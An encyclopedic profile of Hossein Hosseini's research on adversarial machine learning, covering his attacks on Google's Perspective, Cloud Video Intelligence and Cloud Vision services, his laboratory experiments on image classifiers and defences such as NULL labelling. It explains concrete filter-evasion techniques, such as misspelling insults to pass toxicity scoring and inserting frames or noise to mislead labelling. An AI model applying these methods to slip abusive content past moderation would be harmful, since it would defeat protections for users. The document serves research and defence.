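# Hossein Hosseini: Research on the Robustness and Privacy of Machine Learning

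## Career and the problem he worked on

Hossein Hosseini is an electrical engineer who has published on the security and privacy of machine learning, in which programs learn tasks from examples instead of following rules written by people. He received his doctorate from the University of Washington in 2019, and by July 2020 he was publishing from Qualcomm AI Research, a group at the chip maker Qualcomm. He became known in spring 2017, while still a student, when he and his colleagues showed that simple changes to the input could mislead three machine-learning services that Google had just opened to outside developers. One service scored comments for toxicity, one labelled videos and one labelled images.

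On its page about the video study, UW ECE, the university's department of electrical and computer engineering, links to about thirty news items, including ones from The Verge, The Register and Quartz, though several of the listed sites mostly reprint press releases. The work probably appealed to the press partly because readers could follow every step. The team had used Google's own demonstration websites, and its attack on the comment scorer relied on misspellings and stray full stops.

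### Career

*Fast restoration of natural images corrupted by high-density impulse noise* (Hosseini and Marvasti, 2011) addresses a standard problem in image processing. Hosseini and Marvasti worked on it at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, and like Hosseini's other earliest papers, it has nothing to do with attackers. Impulse noise randomly replaces a share of an image's pixel values with the darkest or brightest value, so the picture looks sprinkled with salt and pepper. A program that repairs such an image has to find the damaged pixels and then estimate their original values. To find them, Hosseini and Marvasti used entropy, a measure of how evenly an image's pixels are spread over the available grey values. Noise piles many pixels onto a few values and so lowers the entropy, which in ordinary photographs is around 7 out of a maximum of 8. Their detector removes one suspicious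 grey value at a time until the entropy rises back above 6.

Hosseini, Hessar and Marvasti then developed a faster filter, described in *Real-Time Impulse Noise Suppression from Images Using an Efficient Weighted-Average Filtering* (2014, published in a journal in 2015). It first gives each damaged pixel the value of its nearest clean neighbour, then takes a weighted average over blocks of nine pixels. Clean pixels get weights between 1 and 9, with the highest going to isolated ones because no neighbour repeats their information. Filled-in pixels get a weight of at most one half, and less the farther they are from a clean pixel. The filter took 0.075 seconds per image whether noise covered 50% or 90% of the pixels, while the earlier method took 0.14 to 0.31 seconds.

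Both papers list a Sharif alumni email address for Hosseini, so he had presumably finished a degree there, but neither gives the degree or its date. The name is common, but two details suggest that this is the same man. Farzad Hessar, the second author of the later paper, was already in the electrical engineering department at Washington, where Hosseini next appears. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) also used this same filter in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* to clean up the images they had used to mislead Google's service.

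By August 2016 he was at Washington. In *Learning Temporal Dependence from Time-Series Data with Latent Variables*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2016) asked how to recover a network of influences from measurements over time when part of the system is hidden. In their example, the spread of a disease, contact with a sick person raises someone's susceptibility, which nobody observes, and the illness appears only after a delay that varies from case to case. The paper is about statistics, not security, but the same four authors wrote the paper on Google's comment scorer six months later.

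Radha Poovendran, the senior member of that group, supervised Hosseini's doctorate. He was then chair of the department and had founded its Network Security Lab in 2001. Sreeram Kannan and Baosen Zhang, both assistant professors of electrical engineering, co-authored the time-series paper and *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017). They also co-authored a paper the following month on defending image classifiers, *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (Hosseini, Chen and colleagues, 2017). Baicen Xiao, a fellow doctoral student, joined Hosseini and Poovendran for the studies of Google's video and image services.

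American defence agencies paid for much of this work. The time-series paper and all three Google papers list the same two grants from the Office of Naval Research. The Google papers also list one grant from the Army Research Office and one from the National Science Foundation. Poovendran had also recently won a MURI grant, from a US Defense Department programme for multidisciplinary research. According to the University of Washington, adversarial machine learning was a significant component of it.

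After the Google studies, Hosseini returned to image classifiers in the laboratory. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018), for instance, he and Poovendran misled a classifier by changing the colours of its images. His dissertation, *Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings: Attacks and Defenses* (2019), covers both lines of work. It proposes new attacks on the three commercial Google products and on then state-of-the-art image classification algorithms, along with defences against those attacks. It focuses on attacks at test time, when a finished model is in use. The abstract mentions that attackers can also tamper with the data from which a model learns, but the dissertation does not set out to investigate that threat.

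At Qualcomm the emphasis moved to privacy. *Federated Learning of User Authentication Models* (Hosseini, Yun and colleagues, 2020) and *Federated Learning of User Verification Models Without Sharing Embeddings* (Hosseini, Park and colleagues, 2021) describe ways for many devices to train a shared model that recognises each device's owner by voice or face, without users sharing their recordings or pictures. Both papers have the same six authors, including the machine-learning researchers Christos Louizos and Max Welling. Both list Qualcomm as Hosseini's only affiliation, so identifying this author with the Washington graduate depends on the name, the timing and the subject. The subject is fairly good evidence, because the 2020 paper justifies its whole design by the prospect that people will train and test such models "in adversarial settings", the phrase in the dissertation's title, and examines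 the attacks that a leaked voice or face profile would allow.

The public record of his career stops in 2021 with the second of these papers, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. *Federated Learning Toolkit with Voice-based User Verification Demo*, presented in 2023 by Mandke, Oberst and other researchers from Qualcomm and Microsoft, lists Louizos and another of his former co-authors, Joseph Soriaga, but not Hosseini. His absence from one author list is not enough to conclude that he had left.

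### What researchers knew by early 2017

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered so that a model gets it wrong while a person still sees the original content. For example, changing a few pixels in a photograph of a stop sign might make a classifier label it as a speed limit sign. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that it occurs because these networks respond to their inputs in a largely linear way, so tiny changes to thousands of pixels, each pushing toward the wrong answer, add up to a large change in the output. Their explanation also led to a quick method for making such inputs.

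The usual formal statement, as Hosseini and colleagues give it in the paper on transferability, starts from an input $X$ with correct label $y$. The attacker looks for a changed input

$$X^* = X + \delta X \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta X\| \le \epsilon \cdot \delta_{\max}$$

that the model labels as the attacker wishes. Here $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest change possible and $\epsilon$ the fraction of it that the attacker may use. The size of the change can mean the number of altered pixels or the largest alteration to any single pixel. Either way the limit is a stand-in for what really matters, which is that a person should not be misled. The stand-in is convenient because a computer can check it, but it is narrower than the definition in words. A photograph full of visible specks, or one in which every colour has shifted, breaks the limit easily and still shows a person the same airplane.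 Much of Hosseini's later work sits in that gap.

How alarming an attack is depends on the threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, can do and wants. Hosseini's transferability paper, for example, uses two. In one, the attacker has a small set of labelled images and can query the target. In the other, called the blind model in the paper, the attacker has the images but no contact with the target. The attacker's goal may be to cause any wrong answer or a particular one, which is harder.

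Most early attacks assumed full knowledge of the model's internals. An outsider normally has only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs to a model and read its outputs but cannot see its code, parameters or training data. For example, people who typed a sentence into Google's demonstration page for comments and read the score had black-box access. An attacker learns more from a service that returns a percentage than from one that returns only a label, because the percentage shows whether each small change is helping.

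Limiting attackers to black-box access is not good protection because of transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to mislead another. Two networks with different designs, trained on different collections of handwritten digits, will often misread the same altered image of a 7. For text, the useful version of this property is that a misspelling that works in one comment tends to work in others. In 2016 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues used transferability in a practical attack on models hosted remotely, for instance on Amazon's cloud. The attacker queries the target to collect labels, trains a substitute model on them, makes adversarial examples against the substitute, whose internals the attacker can inspect, and sends those examples to the target.

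The basic vulnerability was already known when Hosseini began to publish on it, and it affected more than image classifiers. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, cite earlier teams who had hidden commands to voice assistants in sounds that people could not understand, and who had attacked face-recognition systems with changes that a person could make in the physical world. In the Google studies, the attacker started with less information. Hosseini and colleagues point out in the paper on the image service that earlier black-box attacks had relied on some information about the training data and on a known list of possible labels, neither of which they had.

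Existing defences against adversarial examples were weak. The obvious one is adversarial training, in which the developer adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. In one of Goodfellow's experiments, this cut the error rate on adversarial inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%, still far above the error rate of under 1% on ordinary inputs. Other defences looked better until researchers tried adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. Defensive distillation, for example, is a training method that hides from an attacker which pixels are worth changing, but researchers with access to the model's parameters found a way to undo its effect. Hosseini and colleagues describe this case and another in which an attacker could craft images that fooled both the classifier and a separate detector for adversarial inputs. Hosseini's own defences also have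 to be tested against adaptive attacks.

### His view of security

Hosseini argues much the same thing in each paper, that developers should design and test machine learning systems for hostile use from the start. The abstract of his dissertation says that models are built with "the implicit assumption that they will be deployed in benign settings", and he considers this a mistake once banks, hospitals and car makers use them. Others had made this argument before him, and the Perspective paper cites a 2006 work titled "Can machine learning be secure?". His main contribution was a set of cases in which a large company had released a product that did not meet this standard.

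The transferability paper gives a reason to expect such failures. Training data cover only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, yet a finished model returns an answer for any input. Nobody has checked its answers in the regions without training data, and an attacker can look for errors there. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that a model should be able to reject an input and pass it to a person. In medicine, a rejection may mean one more test, which is far better than a diagnosis based on tampered data. The argument is weaker where rejections are a heavy burden or where most odd inputs are innocent, as with misspelled comments on a news site.

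The university's press releases quote Hosseini and Poovendran separately, and the more dramatic lines are Poovendran's. Poovendran told the University of Washington that putting a system designed for benign conditions into a hostile environment "can have devastating consequences". In the same release, Hosseini said that a filter is judged by how much abuse it misses and how often it raises a false alarm. He acknowledged that scoring toxicity is difficult, and recommended defences in both the algorithm and the system around it. In UW ECE's April 2017 release on the image service, he said that the weakness "undermines its usability in real-world applications" and that the service should work equally well in adversarial scenarios. He says almost exactly the same thing in the release on the video study. The quotations don't show who first had which idea. For example, Poovendran's line that designers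 generally aim for the best performance "in benign settings" is close to a sentence in the Perspective paper, of which Hosseini is the first author.

There is very little to report on AI risk in any wider sense. The papers on Google's video and image services both cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues on how machine-learning systems might cause accidents, but only as one of several references for the claim that models are vulnerable in adversarial environments. Neither paper discusses its argument. This is too little evidence to attribute to Hosseini any opinion about advanced AI or how governments should regulate it.

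## Tests of Google's public services

Hosseini and his colleagues first tested all three services between 24 February and 7 April 2017. Their papers have similar titles but describe fairly different weaknesses. Perspective, which scores comments, depended heavily on how single words were spelled. Cloud Video Intelligence ignored most of each video, and Cloud Vision failed on images with visible specks.

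### Perspective

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, built Perspective to give each comment a toxicity score. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. To train the model, Google and Jigsaw asked panels of ten people to rate millions of comments on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". The New York Times planned to use the scores to flag comments for its human moderators.

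The demonstration page opened on 23 February, and Hosseini and colleagues tested it the next day. They took nine phrases from the page's examples on climate change, Brexit and the US election, then altered the offensive words by doubling or swapping letters, or by putting a full stop or spaces inside them. The score of a comment ending "you're an idiot" fell from 84% to 20% when they changed "idiot" to "idiiot". "They're stupid, it's getting warmer, we should enjoy it while it lasts" fell from 86% to 2% when they put a full stop inside "stupid". The mean score for the nine phrases fell from about 85% to 14%.

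They also negated the same phrases, mostly by adding "not". "It's not stupid and wrong" scored 83%, only six points below the original, and the nine negated phrases averaged 76%. Hosseini told the University of Washington that a filter should be judged by its missed detections and false alarms. The misspelled phrases tested for the first and the negated phrases for the second. A site that used Perspective to hide every comment scoring above a cut-off, set anywhere from 20% to 64%, would have caught all nine original phrases, missed all nine misspelled ones and wrongly hidden all nine negated ones.

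These results do not measure how often Perspective would have failed in real use. The team tested only nine phrases and found the misspellings by trial and error, without reporting how many attempts each one took. Random errors in toxic words worked less well than the chosen misspellings, and the system was somewhat robust to them. It gave most misspelled or random words a score of 34%. Some of the negated phrases are also odd test cases. For example, a moderator might well want to look at "Will not screw you trump supporters", which scored 68%.

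A score of 84% does not mean that 84% of readers would object. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. They point out that Jigsaw normalised its scores against a set of comments that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike any real comment section.

Hosseini and colleagues suggested three remedies. The first was adversarial training on misspelled insults, though they doubted that anyone could cover every variant of every word. The second was to run a spell-checker before the model, which would catch many of the changes but might raise more false alarms. The third was to temporarily block users after several rejected comments, because an attacker needs a few tries to find a spelling that works. Blocking seems weak against anyone who can first test misspellings on a public demonstration page, especially since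 those that work transfer between phrases. None of the three remedies deals with negation. The team also noticed that the demonstration page let visitors correct the model's scores. If Jigsaw trained on those corrections, attackers could teach the model to accept certain phrases, but the team did not test this.

CJ Adams, a product manager at Jigsaw, said "It's great to see research like this" and invited academics to help find the models' shortcomings, the BBC reported in *Google's troll-hunting AI fooled by typos*. Pete Burnap, a computer scientist at Cardiff University, told the BBC that such problems were typical of language processing and that he expected Jigsaw to add adversarial examples to its training data. Ian Bogost of the Georgia Institute of Technology used Perspective in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence?* as an example of a product that did not deserve to be called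 AI.

The attack exposed a real weakness, but Jigsaw was already warning people not to rely on the tool alone. Its code repository advised against using the software for automated moderation because the models made too many errors, according to a 2017 press article quoted in *Not-in-Perspective* (Alexiou and Mertoguno, 2026).

### Later tests and the closure of Perspective

Jigsaw seems to have dealt with the simplest misspellings fairly soon. According to Aalto University's *Hate speech-detecting AIs are fools for 'love'*, Perspective had become resilient to simple typos by 2018, though other changes to a comment could still mislead it. In *All You Need is "Leet"*, Kahu and Ahuja (2025) ran the altered 2017 phrases through Perspective again and got high toxicity scores. Their paper appeared in 2025 but refers to events of 2018 as "last year", so they probably ran this check around 2019.

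The Aalto work also suggests why misspellings had been so effective. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, compared seven hate-speech detectors from the research literature and found that those that read text word by word were easier to mislead. Such a model has a fixed vocabulary and treats an unfamiliar spelling as an unknown word, so the insult disappears from its input. A model that reads single characters still receives most of the insult's letters. In 2017, Perspective gave nonsense words a uniform score of 34%, which is about what one would expect from a word-based model. Adversarial training helped the detectors but did not completely fix the problem.

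*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar approach later taken by Jigsaw's engineers, a model that reads text as raw bytes and has no fixed vocabulary. The researchers disguised between 0% and 50% of the letters in a public set of comments. Every model they tested got worse as the disguise increased, but the new one beat the older Perspective at every level above zero. Extra training on disguised comments fully restored its performance, and it ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one 86% of the time. This partly answers the worry that nobody can train on every variant of every word, since the model learned from a sample of variants. However, the researchers drew the training and test disguises from the same list. Jigsaw launched the model in December 2021 for ten new languages only, so English comments did not benefit at first.

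Negation was harder to fix. When Alexiou and Mertoguno reran the nine original phrases, Perspective scored them between 0.81 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first negated phrase, which had scored 73% in 2017, now scored 0.80. They do not report scores for the other eight negated phrases and did not rerun the misspelled versions, so their remark that Perspective had not improved much since 2017 applies only to negation. The tests may also be several years older than the paper, since its web references were accessed in April 2022.

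They then added "not" before the most toxic words in two larger sets of comments, 800 in all, and counted a score below 0.5 as correct. Perspective got 0.3% right, or about one comment in each set. This figure probably overstates the weakness, because some of the comments were strings of abuse that remain abusive even with "not" in front of two of the insults.

Their proposed fix splits a comment into parts and reverses the score of each negated part, so that 0.93 for "not an idiot" becomes 0.07. One version raised the share of correct answers to 82% on one set and 87% on the other. But the correct answer was always "harmless", so a filter that let everything through would have scored 100%.

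Swearing caused the same kind of false alarm. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, wrote 250 test sentences, including 18 that used swear words harmlessly, such as to express surprise. Perspective rated all 18 as toxic. It also detected only 5% of the sentences that the researchers considered toxic, such as veiled threats and condescending remarks. The 5% figure is a poor guide to how Perspective handles ordinary comments, because the researchers deliberately kept sentences that it scored low. Together, the retests suggest that Jigsaw taught Perspective to recognise more spellings of an insult, but that its scores still depended more on the insult itself than on the meaning of the sentence.

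Nobody can say exactly when the misspellings stopped working. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a full record of changes. When researchers they cite rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Scores from 2017 and 2022 therefore come from different versions of the model.

At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and AI developers used it both to filter training data and to evaluate the resulting models. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no help with moving to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which will let researchers study its past scores. But repeating Hosseini's experiment requires scoring new misspellings,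 which nobody will be able to do after the service closes unless Jigsaw releases the models.

### Cloud Video Intelligence

Cloud Video Intelligence labeled a video as a whole, identified where the scene changed, and labeled each shot. Google meant it to make videos as searchable as text. According to VICE, it was still in private beta when Hosseini's team tested it.

In the first test, on 24 March 2017, Hosseini and colleagues took three sample videos from Google's page and inserted a still picture every two seconds. The four pictures they used showed a car, a building, a plate of food and a laptop. In all twelve combinations, the service's top label described the inserted picture, with a confidence of 89% or more. The top label for a film about the primatologist Jane Goodall was "Pasta" (99%). They had to insert the picture once a second to change the labels of every shot.

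Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) explained why this worked in *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms*. They first submitted the same videos several times and got identical results, so the service was not choosing its frames at random. They then made a one-minute video in which every frame showed the same building. When they replaced the first frame of every second with a picture of a car, all the labels were about cars, but when they replaced the frame at any later position instead, all the labels were about buildings. Videos with other lengths, frame rates and compression formats gave the same pattern. The service was evidently labelling videos from only the first frame of each second.

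Some arithmetic shows how much this helps an attacker. A one-minute video at 25 frames a second has 1,500 frames. An attacker who replaces the first frame of each second changes 60 of them, or 4% of the video. The service also reads 60 frames, and they are the same 60, so its sample contains nothing of the original. Now suppose that the service picks one frame at random from each second. Each pick has a 1 in 25 chance of hitting a replaced frame, so the sample will contain on average

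$$60 \times \frac{1}{25} = 2.4$$

of the attacker's pictures and about 57.6 original frames. At least one of the attacker's pictures will still turn up about 91% of the time ($1 - 0.96^{60}$). The defence therefore works only if a few stray frames have little effect on the labels.

Hosseini and colleagues tested this remedy without access to Google's code. They replaced frames at random positions and let the service read its usual first frames, which is equivalent to replacing frames at fixed positions and having the service sample at random. Even with two replaced frames per second, twice the rate of the attack, the service returned mostly the original labels and none for the inserted picture. They do not say how many videos they tried, but the result agrees with the arithmetic. The remedy adds almost no computation because the service reads no more frames than before. A small drawback is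 that the same video may get slightly different labels on different days.

The attack exploited a flaw in the ordinary software that chose the frames, whereas most adversarial examples in the research literature make the image recognition fail. Here, the service correctly labelled the pictures of a car. The team also tried videos made of conventional adversarial examples, and the service resisted them. A developer who had tested only the neural network would probably have missed the problem.

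It is less certain that viewers would miss the inserted pictures. The team argued that people need about 50 milliseconds to take in an image, while a frame at this rate lasts only 40. But they did not test viewers, and one of the studies they cited found that people can pick up the meaning of a picture shown for 13 milliseconds. They also found that blending a faint version of the picture into the original frame could mislead the service, and this would be harder to notice.

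In the same paper, the team also attacked the detection of scene changes. They built a simple detector that compares the distribution of grey values in consecutive frames and reports a new shot when the difference is large. Its results mostly agreed with Google's. When they smoothed the frames around each cut until their detector found none, Google's service also treated each of three sample videos as a single shot. It was even easier to create a false cut, by slightly brightening one frame of a still scene. This is another example of transferability, with the team's detector as the substitute model.

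### Cloud Vision

Cloud Vision labels still images, finds faces and reads printed text. On 7 April 2017 Hosseini and colleagues tested it with impulse noise, the salt-and-pepper damage that Hosseini had learned to repair in Tehran. A colour image has three values at each pixel, for red, green and blue, and each runs from 0 (darkest) to 255 (brightest). If $v$ is one of these values in the original image, somewhere between the two extremes, and $\tilde{v}$ is the same value after the noise, then

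$$\Pr(\tilde{v} = 0) = \Pr(\tilde{v} = 255) = \frac{p}{2}, \qquad \Pr(\tilde{v} = v) = 1 - p$$

where $p$ is the noise density. The noise strikes each colour separately, so it touches more of the picture than the density suggests. At $p = 14.25\%$, about 37% of pixels have at least one damaged colour value.

The team started at a density of 5% and added 5 percentage points at a time until every label was unrelated to the original ones, or until the service failed to find the face or text. The service labelled a teapot "Biology" at 10% and an airplane "Bird" at 20%. The 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images, needed an average density of 14.25%, and 35% was enough for all of them. Hiding faces took a higher density, with an average of 23.8% over 40 portraits. Because the team raised the density in steps of 5 points, the lowest density that would have worked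 may be a little below these averages.

The team then cleaned the noisy images with Hosseini's own weighted-average filter, and the service returned mostly the same labels as for the originals. In one example, the service labelled a photograph "Mammal" (92%) and "Gazelle" (91%), but changed the labels to "Ecosystem" and "Leaf" when 10% noise was added. Filtering restored both original labels with the same confidence. A standard smoothing filter also restored most labels for images with Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel value by a random amount. Google could thus have made the service more robust without retraining its model.

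These experiments are better evidence about reliability than about security. Faulty sensors and bad connections produce random noise without any attacker, and a service that labels a noisy picture of a teapot "biology" has a quality problem whether or not anyone is trying to exploit it. The paper warns about both driverless cars in the rain and people who add noise to get banned images past a filter. The team tested neither case, and rain doesn't look much like salt-and-pepper noise. The result still has some bearing on security, because an attacker who searches for a damaging change can do at least as well as one who adds specks at random. The noise densities are therefore an upper limit on how much change an attack needs. The specks are obvious, but that doesn't matter if no person looks at the image before the filter decides.

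The filter's success provides even less evidence about security, because Hosseini had designed it for this kind of noise and the team did not try an adaptive attack. Somebody who knew about the filter could alter the image in another way.

Apte, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images*, found that rotation also affected the labels. They rotated 100 street photographs in steps of 3 degrees. Large rotations removed most of Cloud Vision's high-confidence labels, and straightening the pictures first brought most of them back. This weakness was milder than the one Hosseini found. In two of their examples, the top labels "Landmark" and "Metropolitan Area" changed to "Architecture", which is vaguer but hardly wrong, and their error measure gave no credit for related labels. As in Hosseini's test, the correction worked because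 the researchers knew in advance how the image had been altered. Jigsaw's closure notice covers only Perspective, and it is unclear whether Google has since changed Cloud Vision or Cloud Video Intelligence in response to these results.

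## Laboratory experiments on image classifiers

In the laboratory, Hosseini could choose the training data, inspect the trained model and repeat a test on thousands of images, whereas with Google's services he could only send inputs and read the results. He mostly used three public collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck) and GTSRB (43 kinds of German road sign). Nearly all his classifiers were convolutional neural networks, which detect local patterns such as edges and combine them into larger ones.

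### Negative images and shape

In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) trained classifiers on ordinary pictures and tested them on negatives. A negative reverses a picture's brightness by replacing each pixel's value $X$ for each colour, on a scale from 0 to 1, with $1 - X$. The edges stay where they were, so people can usually still tell what the picture shows.

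| Pictures | Labelled by | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy on negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Classifier | 99.2% | 34.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Classifier | 84.0% | 47.9% |
| Road signs, in colour | Classifier | 98.5% | 12.7% |
| Road signs, in colour | Ten people | 98.5% | 97.3% |

The classifiers were most accurate on negatives of CIFAR-10, which the team attributed to the variety of colours within each class. Birds come in many colours, so a classifier that relied on colour would have done badly even on the training pictures, whereas a given road sign nearly always has the same colours. When the team added shifted and mirrored copies of the digits to the training data, accuracy on ordinary digits stayed at about 99%, but accuracy on negatives fell to 12.4%, close to chance.

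The comparison with people is less fair than it appears from the table. The participants labelled only road signs and had a chart of the signs. Anyone who saw an octagon in strange colours could pick the stop sign, because no other sign has that shape. The classifiers may have failed because their training data contained no negative images, not because they were unable to learn shapes.

Hosseini took up that question in 2018. Psychologists had found that people sort unfamiliar objects by shape more than by colour or size, a tendency known as shape bias. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ritter and colleagues reported the same tendency in a network trained on ImageNet. Given a picture and two possible matches, one with the same shape and one with the same colour, the network chose the same-shape match 68% of the time in one set of pictures and 97% in another.

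These sets were small, so Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, used negatives instead. They trained the same network design on MNIST in three ways. After training on ordinary digits alone, the network labelled 28.3% of negatives correctly. Adding correctly labelled negatives to the training data raised this to 99.5%. For the third network, the team labelled each training negative one digit too high, so that a negative 3 counted as a 4, and the network never gave a negative its true label. All three networks scored 99.5% on ordinary digits, so they could not be told apart by the usual test score alone.

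The network could also apply what it had learned to new digits. With negatives of nine digits in the training data, it recognised 97.7% of the negatives of the tenth. This worked only with batch normalisation, a common technique that keeps the values inside a network in a standard range during training. Without it the figure was 0%, lower than the 12.2% the network achieved after training on no negatives. It had probably learned that a dark digit on a light background was always one of the other nine. Adding pictures of printed letters and their negatives to the training data also raised accuracy on negative digits, from 29.1% to 99.8%.

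Hosseini and colleagues concluded that these networks have no built-in shape bias but can acquire one from suitable training. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since a network can favour shape when choosing between two matches and still fail on images with reversed brightness. The network trained on mislabelled negatives is an artificial case and therefore weak evidence about what ordinary training produces. Colour also may not be the main alternative to shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) reports a preference for surface patterns, and gains in accuracy and robustness from a stronger shape bias.

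### Semantic adversarial examples

In the paper on negatives, Hosseini and colleagues also introduced the term "semantic adversarial example" for an altered input that differs greatly from the original in its pixel values but still shows the same object. Each picture has only one negative, so an attacker has nothing else to try if the classifier gets it right. Hosseini and Poovendran therefore looked for a change that an attacker could adjust, and chose colour.

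They described each pixel by its hue, saturation and value instead of its red, green and blue. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, from 0 (red) through green and blue back to red at 1. Saturation is colourfulness, from 0 for grey to 1 for the strongest colour. Value is the largest of the red, green and blue components and serves as a measure of brightness. The attack adds one number, $\delta_H$, to the hue of every pixel and another, $\delta_S$, to every saturation, and leaves value alone:

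$$h' = (h + \delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad s' = \min\big(1, \max(0, s + \delta_S)\big), \qquad v' = v$$

Here $h$, $s$ and $v$ are the original hue, saturation and value of a pixel, and $h'$, $s'$ and $v'$ the altered ones. The attacker wants the smallest saturation shift, $|\delta_S|$, that changes the classifier's label, because very grey or very gaudy pictures look less natural. The "mod 1" wraps the hue around the colour wheel, so a shift of 0.5 turns a blue sky with hue 0.6 into an orange one with hue 0.1. The minimum and maximum keep the saturation between 0 and 1. Shifting all pixels by the same amount avoids the visible noise that separate shifts would add.

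Hosseini and Poovendran searched for the two numbers at random, with up to 1,000 tries per picture. On try $i$, counting from 0, the program draws $\delta_H$ from the whole colour wheel and $\delta_S$ from between $-i/1000$ and $i/1000$. It stops as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label. The first try therefore changes only the hue, and later tries allow larger changes in saturation. This favours small changes but does not guarantee the smallest possible one. The attacker needs only black-box access to the classifier's labels.

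On CIFAR-10, the attack cut the accuracy of VGG16, a widely used network, from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first random change of hue misled the network on only a little over 14% of pictures, so much of the drop came from trying further changes until one worked. When the attack aimed for one particular wrong label, it succeeded 35.4% of the time.

The attack also cut the accuracy of a network that Madry and colleagues had trained to resist small changes to pixels, then the leading defence, from 87.3% to 8.4%. A colour shift changes pixels by far more than that training covered. When Hosseini and Poovendran trained VGG16 on colour-shifted pictures, its accuracy under attack rose to 69.1%, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell to 89.9%. They warned that this network was probably still vulnerable to other semantic changes.

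These experiments assume that people still recognise the altered pictures. Hosseini and Poovendran included this condition in their definition but did not test it on anyone. They relied on shape bias and on the examples printed in their paper, which they called "smooth and natural-looking".

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested how natural such pictures look. They applied the attack to ImageNet photographs and recruited 74 people who had passed a colour-blindness test. Each participant rated 50 altered and 50 unaltered photographs on a scale from -2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The altered photographs averaged -1.06 and the unaltered ones 0.92. This gap of 1.98 exceeded the 0.2 that the researchers would have accepted as imperceptible, so the results contradicted the claim that the pictures look natural. The classifier they attacked was robust, which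 may have forced the attack to use stronger colours than VGG16 would have required. Participants still rated the colour-shifted photographs as more real than those from four of the five newer attacks in the study.

But people can notice the altered colours in a photograph of a lizard and still see a lizard. Fazlija and colleagues asked people whether the photographs looked modified, not what they showed, so neither study tested whether people still recognise the objects. It seems safe to assume that they do for trucks and frogs, but less safe where colour helps define the class, as with ripe and unripe tomatoes.

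### NULL labelling and dropped pixels

In the 2017 paper on transferability, Hosseini and colleagues first tested attacks under a "blind" threat model, in which the attacker cannot query the target. The attacker had only 100 handwritten digits for training a substitute network and 50 for checking it. When the attack changed 10% of the pixels, or about 78 out of 784, 66% of the transferred examples made the target give the wrong digit the attacker had chosen. At 20% of the pixels, the rate was 78%. Papernot and colleagues had previously reached about 56% with larger changes and an attacker who could query the target.

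The team also used Amazon's and Microsoft's machine-learning platforms to train classifiers on the same digits and road signs. The attacks transferred to these classifiers too, though less well to the road-sign classifier on Amazon's platform, which got only 73% of unaltered signs right. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that such an inaccurate classifier is hard to steer towards a particular wrong answer.

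Their defence, NULL labelling, gives the classifier one extra label for inputs that it should reject. The developer first trains the classifier briefly on ordinary images and then measures how many pixels an attacker must change to cause a mistake. Suppose that changing at most 5% of the pixels is enough for 60% of the images. The method then assigns a NULL probability of 0.6 to any image with 5% of its pixels changed. In the main stage of training, the classifier learns from both ordinary images and fresh adversarial examples. If $p$ is the NULL probability, $q$ the confidence that the developer wants on ordinary images and $K$ the number of real labels, the classifier learns to give

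$$\text{NULL: } p, \qquad \text{correct label: } q(1-p), \qquad \text{each other label: } \frac{(1-q)(1-p)}{K-1}$$

For ten digits with $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0.6$, the correct digit gets a probability of 0.36 and each of the others about 0.004. The NULL probability rises gradually because new ordinary images also differ slightly from the training data, and a classifier that rejected every deviation would reject many of these images.

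NULL labelling had almost no effect on accuracy on unaltered images, which was 99.46% for digits (99.35% without it) and 97.37% for road signs (97.77% without it). None of the transferred attacks on digits succeeded. On road signs, the success rate was near zero for attacks that changed a few pixels and below 10% for attacks that changed every pixel slightly. Attackers who could query the classifier gained little, because it labelled most of their altered images NULL.

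However, the attackers in this test were weak, because they trained their substitutes on only 100 digits or 150 road signs. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that more data makes the attack more successful. In *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues tested nine later defences against attackers who had between 1% and 100% of the training data, and even 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images. They did not test NULL labelling, but they found some support for its logic. Two of the three defences that helped substantially could reject inputs, and an attacker cannot use a rejected input to train an ordinary substitute.

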